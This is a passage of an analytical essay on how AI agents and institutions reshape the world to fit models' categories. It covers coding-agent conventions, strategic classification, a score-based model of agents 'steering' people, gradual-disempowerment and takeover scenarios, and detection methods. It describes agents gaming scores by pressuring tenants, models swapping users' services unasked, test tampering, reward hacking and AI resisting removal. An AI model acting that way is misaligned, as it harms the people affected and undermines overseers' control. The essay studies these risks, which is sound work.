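The engineers then had to write down what they knew, because Codex can't access design decisions made in a chat. Lopopolo says anything it can't access while running "effectively doesn't exist". They first tried one long instruction file, but it left Codex less room for the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a table of contents, about 100 lines long, for a folder of designs, plans and quality grades. Another agent regularly searches the folder for documents that no longer match the code.

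Some of this is local knowledge, and writing it down helps anyone who joins the team. But the files can hold only what somebody has managed to put into words. An engineer's vague sense that a design will cause trouble later has no effect on the code until the engineer turns it into a rule.

The team also chose technologies to suit Codex. It preferred those that programmers call "boring", because their interfaces rarely change and the model's training data included many examples of them. When an outside library was hard for Codex to inspect, the team sometimes found it easier to have Codex rewrite the part the team needed. For example, it replaced a common package that limits how many tasks run at once with its own version, which connects to the product's monitoring and has tests that cover every line.

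Codex wrote all of this, but the engineers, as its operators, made the decisions. Rearranging the code was much cheaper for them than training a better model. Lopopolo mentions one small choice that seems to have been Codex's own. It tends to use a library called Zod to check the form of incoming data, which the rules require without saying how.

The repository differed from the German forests in that it started empty, so imposing order on it didn't displace anyone who relied on it, as villagers had relied on the forests for berries and firewood. The people who imposed the order could also change it the next day. Keeping the repository orderly took work, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. The team at first spent every Friday cleaning up, and now has agents do this continuously. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the structure will hold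 together over years. Good early results may not last, as German foresters found after a first crop of spruce that did very well.

### Notes addressed to agents

OpenAI sells Codex and had good reason to make the experiment work, so its repository may be an extreme case. Many other projects have taken a smaller step in the same direction by adding instruction files for agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. In October 2026, 26% had such a file, as did 60% of the 89 most popular.

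Coding agents appear to be more common in new software projects than in older ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found traces of agent files in 60% of projects started after August 2025, compared with 15% of older ones. Agents also wrote the first draft of more than 40% of all proposed code changes in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub's annual figures, as summarised in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

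The typical set of instructions in Zarzycki's census is about 800 words long. It tells the agent how to build the program, which conventions to follow and what to check before declaring the work finished. People used to learn most of this from colleagues who reviewed their first attempts. An agent often starts without this knowledge, so the maintainers write it down.

Whether agent files help is still disputed, and Zarzycki cites controlled studies with mixed results. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub figures showing that new repositories with the files averaged eight times as many saved changes as those without. These figures don't settle the question, because busy projects may be more likely to add the files.

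One kind of note counters the preference for familiar technology. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, adds a warning to the instruction file that its interfaces may differ from those in the model's training data. Zarzycki found this warning in 44 projects. The makers of Next.js changed their interfaces and told the agent to learn the new ones, rather than keeping the old ones to match the model's training.

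Coding agents readily adapt to existing code. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents on small choices, such as whether to name a yes-or-no field with the prefix "is". With nothing to copy, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

These results are more reassuring for old projects than for new ones, because in an empty repository the agent's defaults become the code that later agents copy. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* therefore advises teams to write the first few components carefully before letting an AI tool produce the rest.

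### What models pick when nobody chooses for them

The largest of those early decisions is which programming language to use. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model to write the initial code for five projects that need speed or control over memory, such as a trading platform that must respond almost instantly. They collected 100 answers per project from each model.

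Python is easy to write but slow to run, and programmers usually prefer languages such as C++ or Rust for this kind of work. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. They also used NumPy, a library for numerical work, for 192 of 305 smaller tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. When the researchers asked the models to recommend a technology, the recommendations did not reliably predict what the models then used.

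Newer models choose programming languages differently. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rebuild 200 programs in any language, giving them each finished program and its manual but not the original code. The models chose Python in 36% of runs, Rust in 25% and Go in 20%.

The two studies set different tasks, so the fall from 58% to 36% only roughly indicates change. Most of the programs in *ProgramBench* had been written in Rust, Go, C or C++, and their behaviour may have hinted at the original language. But the use of Rust rose from none to a quarter of runs, which is hard to explain by the tasks alone. The habit that Twist and colleagues found was specific to certain models at the time.

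The models' language choices weren't always good. When Yang and colleagues barred them from using the original program's language, Python's share rose to 51%, yet all three GPT models scored about 4% better. The researchers conclude that models may not reliably identify which language suits both the task and their own abilities.

Today's coding agents can write code in unfamiliar languages, but it costs more. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examines 34 chess programs that agents wrote in languages ranging from mainstream ones to COBOL, a business language from 1959, and found no category of language they couldn't use. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) compared Python, Java, Rust and OCaml on problems of matched difficulty. They found large differences in how much text the agents had to produce,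 partly because the agents kept writing code that failed to compile in languages they knew less well. A team that pays for each word an agent writes therefore has a reason to choose a language the agent knows well.

Models' choices of outside tools are similarly mixed. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by the firm amplifying.ai, reports on 810 requests to Claude Fable 5, such as "add caching", none of which named a tool. The model wrote its own code instead of adopting a product in 21% of cases, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when it did choose a product, it sometimes picked the same one every time, including Stripe for payments all 21 times and GitHub Actions for automated testing all 55 times. The firm sells private versions of this benchmark to companies that want models to pick their products, so it gains if those companies worry about the results.

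In these experiments the agent makes the choice only because somebody left it open. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes research in which models favoured certain cloud companies and sometimes replaced the services in a user's existing code with others. This is the clearest case of an agent changing things unasked. It fits poorly with the obedient agents in *Precedent or Intent?*, but those agents were choosing names and formats, in which few companies have a commercial interest.

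### The convenience loop

People adapt to these preferences too. In August 2025 TypeScript passed Python and JavaScript to become the language with the most contributors on GitHub, after growing by 66% in a year. TypeScript is a version of JavaScript in which programmers can declare what type of data each variable holds. Andrea Griffiths, who works for GitHub, attributes much of its rise to a "convenience loop". InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* describes how AI tools make a language easier to use, so more people use it and publish code in it. The next models then have more examples to learn from, and they make the language easier still.

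Types help because they let a type checker catch mistakes in a model's code, such as dividing a customer's name by a number, before anyone runs the program. InfoQ cites a study in which 94% of the compilation errors in code from language models were type errors. In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit, who leads the company's research group, says he wants "a fast way to know whether that code is correct".

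The loop would be an auto-induced distributional shift, since the models' output would change the data that later models train on. This could happen without any model seeking it, because programmers would make the change for their own convenience and companies that train on public code would then train on the result.

New languages would be at the greatest disadvantage. Anders Hejlsberg, who leads the design of TypeScript, told GitHub that a model's skill in a language is proportional to how much of that language was in its training data. A new language has few examples, so AI tools handle it badly and fewer people write in it as a result.

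Each step is plausible, but the evidence that the loop caused TypeScript's rise is weak. Several popular frameworks had begun setting up new projects in TypeScript by default, which would have raised its numbers even without AI. Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub's #1 Programming Language in 2025* also puts TypeScript's lead at only about 42,000 contributors out of 2.6 million, and Python had grown by nearly 50% that year.

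Other languages don't fit this explanation well. Java, C# and Kotlin all have strict types, and models have been trained on a vast amount of Java, yet Robbes and colleagues found all three under-represented among new projects that use agents. Shell scripting has hardly any types, yet GitHub reports that its use in AI-generated projects grew by 206%. Gazit attributes this growth to agents taking over a task that few people enjoy. If so, AI tools can also widen the choice of languages by removing the tedium that kept people away from some of them. GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, presents both trends as effects of AI. Researchers would need to compare similar programmers with and without the tools to separate AI's influence from that of the frameworks.

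### Websites with two kinds of reader

Website owners have also begun to adapt their sites to AI systems. It's FOSS, a news site about open-source software, published an article by Rudra (2025) on GitHub's statistics as an ordinary web page with pictures and menus. It also serves the article as plain text, with simple labels for author and subject, under an index of the site's contents meant for AI systems.

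Such an index usually goes in a file called llms.txt, a format that the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed in 2024. SE Ranking, which sells marketing software, looked for the file on about 300,000 websites in 2025 and found it on roughly one in ten. It found no sign that having the file made AI systems more likely to cite a site. Many owners had apparently adapted their sites for a benefit that did not exist, or did not exist yet. The format seems more useful for technical manuals. OpenAI's Codex repository, for instance, keeps copies of manuals for outside tools in files with "llms" in their names.

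Companies that sell software to programmers have a more immediate reason to adapt, because an agent may now decide whether to use their product. In one of amplifying.ai's examples, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own login system because Supabase, a database service, requires an account that only a person can open. It left a note about where Supabase could be added later. Amplifying.ai advises vendors to remove the sign-up form, which made sense for human customers but is an obstacle for agents.

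In these cases, people adapt to the system that evaluates them in the hope that it will select them, much as growers bred tomatoes to suit the harvester. This is a kind of enveloping, but it doesn't require destroying what already exists. A website can keep its pages for human readers and add a version for AI systems with little extra work, though its owner may then stop maintaining the human pages.

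### An applicant and a score

When the thing under judgement is a person, economists and computer scientists have a standard way to describe the response. Moritz Hardt and three co-authors set it out in *Strategic Classification* (2016). A person whose true features are x can present features x′ instead. The person chooses x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the value of the decision that x′ will bring and c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′.

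Suppose a program scores job applications from 0 to 100 and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. An interview is worth ten hours of an applicant's time, and raising the score by one point takes an hour of rewriting. An applicant whose honest application would score 63 spends seven hours to reach 70, which is three hours less than the interview is worth to her. An applicant at 55 would need fifteen hours, so she sends the honest version and gets no interview.

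Everyone with an honest score between 60 and 70 will therefore submit an application that scores exactly 70. The employer can no longer tell them apart, and could respond by raising the cutoff to 80. Now only people whose honest score is at least 70 will find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the employer again interviews the group it wanted. But an applicant with an honest 71 must spend nine hours to get an interview she would once have got without that work.

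If a chatbot cuts the work to ten minutes a point, an applicant can add 60 points in ten hours. Anyone with an honest score above 10 can then reach a cutoff of 70, and anyone above 40 could reach even a cutoff of 100. Applicants who don't use a chatbot, or can't afford a good one, still need as much time per point as before.

The formula treats all ways of raising a score alike. An applicant could spend those hours learning to use a spreadsheet or adding the word "spreadsheet" to an application. Hardt and his co-authors give the example of a college that finds that students from homes with many books do well. If the college starts to admit people on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. As with France's tax on doors and windows, the measure becomes less accurate as people respond to it. The employer then learns less about applicants from the program's categories,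 even though the applications fit them neatly.

### Guessing what the machine wants

In the model, people know how the program scores them. In practice they often have to guess, and they tend to guess alike. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse report twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive and emotional than people who expected a human one.

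The explanation seems to be a common belief that AI values analysis above feeling. When the researchers prompted people to question that belief, the effect shrank. So the belief can change how applicants describe themselves, whatever the program rewards. An employer whose software looks for warmth might get applications from people trying to appear analytical.

The participants changed how they described themselves during a short task, which doesn't show that anyone became more analytical. For this to be one of Ian Hacking's looping effects, people would have to start acting as they described themselves. But the changed answers could have consequences sooner, because employers who use them to choose candidates may hire different people than they otherwise would.

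There is also some evidence that language models prefer prose written by language models. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the machine-written description. Human raters had a weaker preference for the machine-written descriptions, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

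The researchers used few human raters, and some of the models were also influenced by which item came first. All the models are now old, and models' choice of programming language has changed since Twist's study, so today's models may not share the preference. Still, a seller who suspects that a shopping agent prefers machine-written descriptions can generate one in seconds. The cost in the formula is close to zero, so even a slight preference could be enough to make human-written descriptions rare. This could happen without any agent trying to bring it about, because sellers would be adapting to the models' choices.

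### Better manuals and fewer alternatives

Some of these changes can also help people who never use an agent. A newcomer to a project can read build and test instructions that only the maintainers used to know. Type checkers catch people's mistakes as well as a model's. When OpenAI released its Atlas browser in 2025, it suggested that website owners add the labels that screen readers use, because these also help its agent find the right button. Campaigners for blind users had asked for such labels for years.

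Documents written for agents don't always work well for people. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions give no reason. An agent may have no trouble obeying such a rule, but a person who doesn't know why it exists can't easily tell when it has stopped making sense.

The loss of variety is harder to assess, because variety in software is partly waste. Nearly 80% of new repositories already use just six languages, according to It's FOSS's *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, and most programmers are glad not to have to learn dozens more. Twist and colleagues worry more about promising new projects that models don't recommend, and about a cycle in which models trained on their own output offer less and less choice. They also warn that models may steer people towards insecure tools.

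More variety would not automatically make software safer. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code for 64% of login-related requests. If thousands of projects each write their own login system, a single flaw is less likely to affect them all, but nobody outside each project will have checked its code. With a shared library, one repair can protect everyone who installs it. I am more concerned about whether somebody is maintaining an alternative than about how many projects use the same library.

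How easily people can reverse the change also matters. Agents have already translated a chess program from Java into Rust and COBOL, so a team that regrets its choice of programming language can switch. But a job applicant seldom learns how hiring software scored her, so if she hid her intuition when showing it would have raised her score, she will probably hide it again next time.

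## Whether greater capability strengthens or weakens the pressure

Newer language models choose from a wider range of programming languages than older models did, so programmers may have less reason to rearrange their code for the next generation of agents. But people also tend to give more capable agents more permissions, which let the agents rearrange more things themselves. Writers on AI disagree about which effect will be larger.

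### Gains and costs

An agent that maximises its score has reason to steer rather than learn when

G_S − C_S > G_L − C_L

G_S is the number of points the agent would gain by changing the world to suit its model, and C_S is the number it would lose by doing so. G_L and C_L are the points it would gain and lose by improving the model. As with the recycling robot, harm to other people counts only if it affects the score. If neither change would gain more points than it loses, the agent does best to leave both the world and its model alone.

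Greater capability should increase the benefits and reduce the drawbacks of both adapting to the world and reshaping it, so it could favour either option. Suppose a city uses an agent to process building permits. It gives the agent a point for every application completed without help from staff and deducts points for computing time and complaints. Of 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 describe something unusual, such as a houseboat or a straw-bale house. The agent can learn to read these plans, or it can question them so often that architects give up and submit standard designs.

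A housing association uses another agent to book repairs. It gives the agent a point for every visit when the tenant is home and deducts points the same way the city does. Of 10,000 visits a year, 2,000 fail, mostly because of things nobody could foresee, such as a child's fever. The agent can learn tenants' habits or press tenants to stay in. A weak version can only send reminders. The association lets a stronger version manage the waiting list, and that version moves anyone who misses a visit to the back of the queue.

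| Agent | Learning: gain − cost | Steering: gain − cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits, weaker | 800 − 500 = 300 | 1,500 − 900 = 600 | Steering |
| Permits, stronger | 1,900 − 100 = 1,800 | 1,800 − 600 = 1,200 | Learning |
| Repairs, weaker | 300 − 100 = 200 | 500 − 400 = 100 | Learning |
| Repairs, stronger | 400 − 50 = 350 | 1,600 − 200 = 1,400 | Steering |

The stronger permit agent could wear architects down with less effort than the weaker one, but it does better by learning because it can now read nearly every plan. The stronger repairs agent is only slightly better at predicting who will be at home, but its control of the waiting list makes steering far more effective.

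An agent can also do both, so the amount of error left after learning matters. The stronger permit agent would have 100 unusual applications left, and it would be foolish to give up 600 points to eliminate them. The stronger repairs agent would still have 1,600 failed visits. If its threats prevent four-fifths of those, it gains another 1,280 points and loses 200.

Most of those visits fail because of chance events that no model could predict. So even an agent with a perfect model would gain by making its surroundings less random, if chance events lowered its score and steering took little enough effort. A better score could remove this incentive, for example if the association stopped counting missed visits that nobody could have foreseen.

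### Why steering might become more attractive

Steering takes little effort for an agent that already has authority. The permit agent can wear architects down only because the city put it in charge of applications. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will lead people to hand over much more such authority. In their account, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. An automated administration could also put new regulations into effect almost at once, so an agent seeking a rule change might have no official to persuade.

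Predictable surroundings are also useful for almost any goal, because they make plans more reliable. Suppose each step of a plan goes as the agent expects 90% of the time. A three-step plan then works 73% of the time and a ten-step plan only 35% of the time. If each step were 99% reliable, the figures would be 97% and 90%. Longer plans gain much more from predictability, so agents that plan further ahead have more reason to want it. But agents can often revise a plan when a step fails, and where the uncertainty comes from ignorance, better forecasts would help as much as reshaping the world.

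Governments may want predictability for similar reasons. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials whose makers can control them would not take bribes, build their own power or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A ruler might want all three, though only the first is clearly good for the public.

Large numbers of AI agents may also work together better if they share goals and formats. In a comment on a 2019 post about AI risk, Wei Dai argues that AI systems could avoid many of the coordination difficulties that limit human organisations by merging their goals or becoming copies of one another. Dai suggests that this could encourage them to settle their values early, to make merging easier. The same reasoning might apply to records, since a million copies of the permit agent could pass cases to one another more easily if every building fitted the same form.

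The argument about formats looks weaker now that language models can translate between them. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give the example of the American armed forces, whose branches use such different terms that the Department of Defense has a programme to create common definitions. Language models could instead translate each branch's jargon, so nobody would have to give it up. But they warn that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and that a smooth translation could hide them.

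Training could also strengthen the pressure by favouring results that are easy to check, as AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error helps much less if the goal is for Bob to work out whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he has decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap. A police force, for example, would get better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime.

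The experiments on reward hacking support part of this argument, since they show models finding unintended ways to score well. But a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it, and an agent that can falsify its record this easily has less reason to change the world to fit its categories.

Things that suit AI systems could spread even if no agent tries to spread them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once AI systems create and select much of culture, they may favour material that is easy for them to understand and pass on. Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People shared its conversations widely, so they became part of the training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was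 small, and companies now usually train their public models to avoid this behaviour. The case shows that a pattern can spread from one model to another, but not that such patterns displace human culture.

### Why learning might become more attractive

Scott's officials simplified because they couldn't cope with every village's own customs, but language models may be able to. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) builds on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between *thin description*, which records a fact or a number without its context, and *thick description*, which explains what it means to the people involved.

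Their main example is the Kula Ring, in which people from the Trobriand Islands crossed dangerous waters in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A record of the trades alone would make the journeys look pointless. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found that the objects were signs of achievement and standing, which a reader needs to know to understand the trade.

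Until recently only people could write or interpret thick descriptions, so large institutions relied on standard measures. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do at least part of this work on a large scale. A hospital that judges its care by length of stay and readmissions, for example, could also consider what patients say about their recovery. Learning about people would then be more useful and take less effort, and institutions would lose an important reason to simplify people's lives to suit their records. The proposal still faces hard problems, such as preserving context and leaving room for more than one interpretation.

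Language models may do worst on cases that fit their categories poorly. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) note that large models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. According to research cited by Farrell and Shalizi, an official can use an unusual case to refine their understanding of a policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence.

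This is a serious problem for cases that are rare everywhere, but many misfits are rare only in one institution's files. A city may receive one houseboat application in ten years, while training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes thousands of descriptions of houseboats. More capable models should therefore reduce the number of misfits, but genuinely new cases will remain difficult.

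Being able to understand a case also doesn't give an agent a reason to handle it well. If a hospital's agent is rewarded only for short stays, it could read every patient's account of their recovery to work out which ones it could talk into leaving early.

A capable agent may have another reason not to remove variety, since it might need the information later. Farrell and Shalizi describe this problem in police states, where repressing dissent also suppresses the behaviour that a model could use to learn to predict unrest. False records can have much worse effects. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests and the central government took grain based on those figures, leaving more than 30 million people to starve.

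An agent that foresaw such losses would count them as a reason against steering, and a more capable agent should foresee more of them. But the agent would have to care about results far enough in the future. An agent whose score depends only on this quarter's results has no reason to preserve information that will be useful in ten years.

People also resist. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials have responded by manipulating the statistics. Farrell and Shalizi expect the manipulation to continue if leaders switch to reports from language models, because officials can have their subordinates write documents that influence the reports. This resistance limits what a central system can achieve, but it also gives the system false information about how well its categories fit.

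Work on performative power showed that competition reduces how far any one firm can move a population, and rival AI systems could likewise limit one another. Competition does less to prevent a change that all the rivals have reason to make, such as California's move to machine-picked tomatoes. If every city's permit agent earns points for standard applications, architects can't avoid the pressure to standardize by moving to another city.

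### How the pressure could become catastrophic

A permit agent that discourages houseboats is a nuisance, but several more things would have to happen before this sort of pressure could threaten a whole society.

Institutions would first have to delegate important decisions. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, distinguish between automating a task, such as calculating tax bills under existing rules, and optimising a policy, such as experimenting with the rules to reduce inequality. They argue that a system that optimises policy could cause trouble by working "too well", because it would pursue one goal at the expense of others that citizens value.

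Farrell and Shalizi discuss the Work Projects Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression and had to balance reviving the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. No formula can settle that choice objectively, so whoever sets an agent's score makes a political decision, which the agent then applies to everyone.

Governments have already begun to delegate, though mostly narrower tasks. Mökander and Schroeder mention immigration checks in New Zealand and a system that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They also see an advantage in optimisation, because a government has to state its goal explicitly and people can then debate it.

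Exceptions would then have to disappear. Officials who deal with the public often have some freedom to bend a rule. Mökander and Schroeder cite an argument that automation can make people freer by removing this discretion, because their treatment no longer depends on an official's whims. This benefits people who would otherwise face a prejudiced official, but it also removes someone who might notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. In Jharkhand, the cancellation of unlinked ration cards left real families recorded as "fake".

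People would also have to lose the ability to object or leave. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI-drafted laws written for "machine-compatibility over human understanding", which people would need an AI's help to interpret. They also note that governments depend on their citizens for taxes, work and military service. Some oil-rich states depend less on taxpayers and have become less responsive to them, and a state funded by AI profits might do the same. Scott thought the worst disasters needed a state willing to use force and a public too weak to resist, and automated police and soldiers could help create both.

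Measurable improvements could gradually make people more dependent. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and carry out one's plans even when others are hostile. It argues that efficiency is easy to measure in the short term, while the benefits of autonomy appear later and are harder to measure. A town that closes its permit office saves money every year, and residents may not miss the office until the agent makes a serious mistake.

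In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He said that "eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes," because people would have no alternative to the AI workers, which could also stop anyone trying to remove them.

Finally, the errors would have to become invisible. Once architects stop designing houseboats, the permit agent's records show its categories fitting very well, and engineers have no failures to learn from.

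The result could be a slow decline in which people can't get what they need and no record shows it, or it could be a sudden failure. Christiano describes a conflict or natural disaster that pushes automated systems into conditions unlike those they trained on. Many of them then fail together, and each failure makes the others worse. Institutions that have all removed the same exceptions would be especially vulnerable, much as spruces of the same age fell together in storms.

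| Step | Evidence from history | Evidence involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions delegate decisions | Strong | Strong for narrow tasks, weaker for whole policies |
| Exceptions disappear | Strong in particular cases | Limited, mostly from simulations |
| People cannot object or leave | Strong in particular cases | Little |
| Errors vanish from the data | Some documented cases | Theory and simulations |
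| Failures spread across society | Some, mostly under authoritarian rule | None |

There is much less evidence for the later steps than for the first. If the five steps were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. But they are probably not independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area makes it easier to lose it in others, because companies can use their wealth to shape both politics and culture.

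They also warn that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI's owners and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. A financial crisis or public backlash could interrupt it, and people might use the pause to restore some of the exceptions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of this risk would have to be managed after AI systems are in use, by controlling how they enter society and ensuring that people's basic needs are met.

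### Four forecasts

Christiano expects greater capability to strengthen the pressure towards whatever institutions measure. If he is right, we should see reported life satisfaction, recorded crime and company profits improve faster than people's lives do, and informed observers disagree about whether things are going well. Reform would also become harder, because systems that pursue simple goals would work against it. *What failure looks like* adds that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well only while they needed people's approval.

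Christiano doesn't consider this the most likely future. In his replies to comments on the post, he writes that in his median outcome, people solve *intent alignment* (getting AI systems to try to do what people want) well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubts that the slow decline would last long. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo problems such as manipulative social media. On this view, greater capability would help people notice when a measure had stopped tracking what they cared about.

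Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI system did what its operator asked. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this need will shrink as AI improves. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If that share fell sharply, they predict that governments and markets would become less responsive to ordinary people and harder for them to understand, perhaps even as average incomes rose. If institutions remained just as responsive after such a fall, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on historical comparisons, and no society has yet replaced most of its workers.

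Farrell and his co-authors compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also produce simplified summaries of complicated societies. They expect AI to have blind spots of its own and to cause new disputes over who benefits from them. People may find it hard to explain how an AI system has harmed them, as did farmers who suspected they were being cheated through Chicago's grain grades. They think large models could make culture more uniform or more diverse, depending on how people build and use them. They point out that societies eventually developed editors and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banking, but only after sustained effort.

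This position gives no clear answer on whether greater capability strengthens or weakens the pressure. Farrell and Shalizi offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. The 2025 paper also argues that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them larger won't change this. That claim is harder to defend now that agents built on large models can write whole programs and tamper with their own tests. But the comparison with bureaucracies doesn't depend on that claim, since a forestry administration could reshape a landscape without having a mind.

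Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to earlier technologies such as electricity and expect people to remain in control of it. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the products that use it and the spread of those products. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability affects the economy.

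If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, agents will probably gain control over important institutions slowly, and people will probably have many chances to correct mistakes. The kind of adaptation seen in OpenAI's codebase would come early in software, where changes are easy to reverse, and much later in courts and hospitals. They present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so it doesn't rule out worse outcomes.

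They also prefer *resilience*, or spreading defences across society, to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which would rely on a single chokepoint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they should have made clearer that resilience also matters for diffuse risks. The gradual loss of misfits would be one such risk, and a society could guard against it by keeping some human officials and alternative services even when an agent seemed to do the job better.

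*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Slow change isn't necessarily safe. It gives people time to correct a mistake, but they have to notice it first. German foresters learned what they had been removing only with the second crop of spruce, about a century later.

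## How the pressure could be detected

An agent's owners can miss a loss if they look only at its score, as German foresters did when they relied on timber records. For example, a city's permit agent scores better if it has learned to read plans for houseboats, but also if architects have stopped submitting them. To tell which has happened, investigators have to test the model and its surroundings separately, and find out what happened to the cases that didn't fit the agent's categories.

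Some checks are possible before an agent goes into use. A causal influence diagram shows which routes to a higher score might exist, and unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues show whether a training method leads a learner to take them. But neither can show how architects will respond to the agent once it is in use.

### Two models and two sets of cases

The most direct test compares the old model with the current one on both old and new cases. Suppose the permit agent uses a model to sort applications by type of building. The city keeps last year's model and some of last year's applications, and collects a similar sample this year. Staff who have nothing to do with the agent determine the correct building type for every application, then run both models on both samples.

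| | Last year's applications | This year's applications |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% wrong | 14% wrong |
| New model | 22% wrong | 12% wrong |

The city's error rate has fallen 13 points, from 25% last year to 12% this year. The new model gets 22% of last year's applications wrong, so only 3 of those points come from learning. The same model's error rate is 10 points lower on this year's applications, and that difference comes from changes in the world.

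The old model has not changed, yet its error fell from 25% to 14% on this year's applications, so the applications have become easier for both models. If its error had risen to 30%, the applications would have become harder for the old model and easier for the new one. This could happen if architects had begun to write their plans to suit the new model.

The split depends slightly on which model one holds fixed. With the old model held fixed, changes in the world account for 11 points and learning for the other 2. The city should therefore publish all four error rates.

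The test can go wrong in several ways. If engineers trained the new model on the same sample of last year's applications, it will do unusually well on them, and the test will overstate how much it learned. If the agent supplies the "right" answers, it can hide its errors, for example by recording a houseboat as a bungalow. This year's sample also can't include applications that architects decided not to send.

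Even a perfect version of the test doesn't show that the agent changed the applications. They might have changed because mortgage rates rose or because the only local builder of straw-bale houses retired. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second part of the gain steering, but their framework leaves out every cause of changing data except the model's own use. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish the two kinds of cause with a hospital example. An ageing population changes who needs treatment whatever software a hospital uses, while a system for prioritising patients may change who turns up.

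Ordinary software for detecting *concept drift*, a change over time in the data a model receives, cannot distinguish changes the model caused from other changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out this limitation. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) sorts drift by its causal origin and shows with simulated data that different origins produce different patterns, which may help identify the cause. In a real city, where several things change at once, an experiment would be more convincing than these patterns.

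### Randomised holdouts

To find out what the agent caused, the city has to know what would have happened without it. It can estimate this by leaving a random set of districts, called a *holdout*, with human clerks. Suppose unusual buildings made up 20% of applications everywhere at the start, and a year later they make up 8% in districts with the agent and 17% in the holdout. About 3 points of the 12-point fall would have happened anyway, and the agent caused the other 9. The researchers in Jharkhand used a similar design when they left 45 blocks without the fingerprint check.

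A holdout needs enough cases. If each group of districts normally gets 20 houseboat applications a year, a result of 20 in one group and 12 in the other could easily be chance. The two groups also need to be separate. An architect who works in both may stop designing houseboats altogether, which would lower the number in the holdout too and make the agent's effect look smaller.

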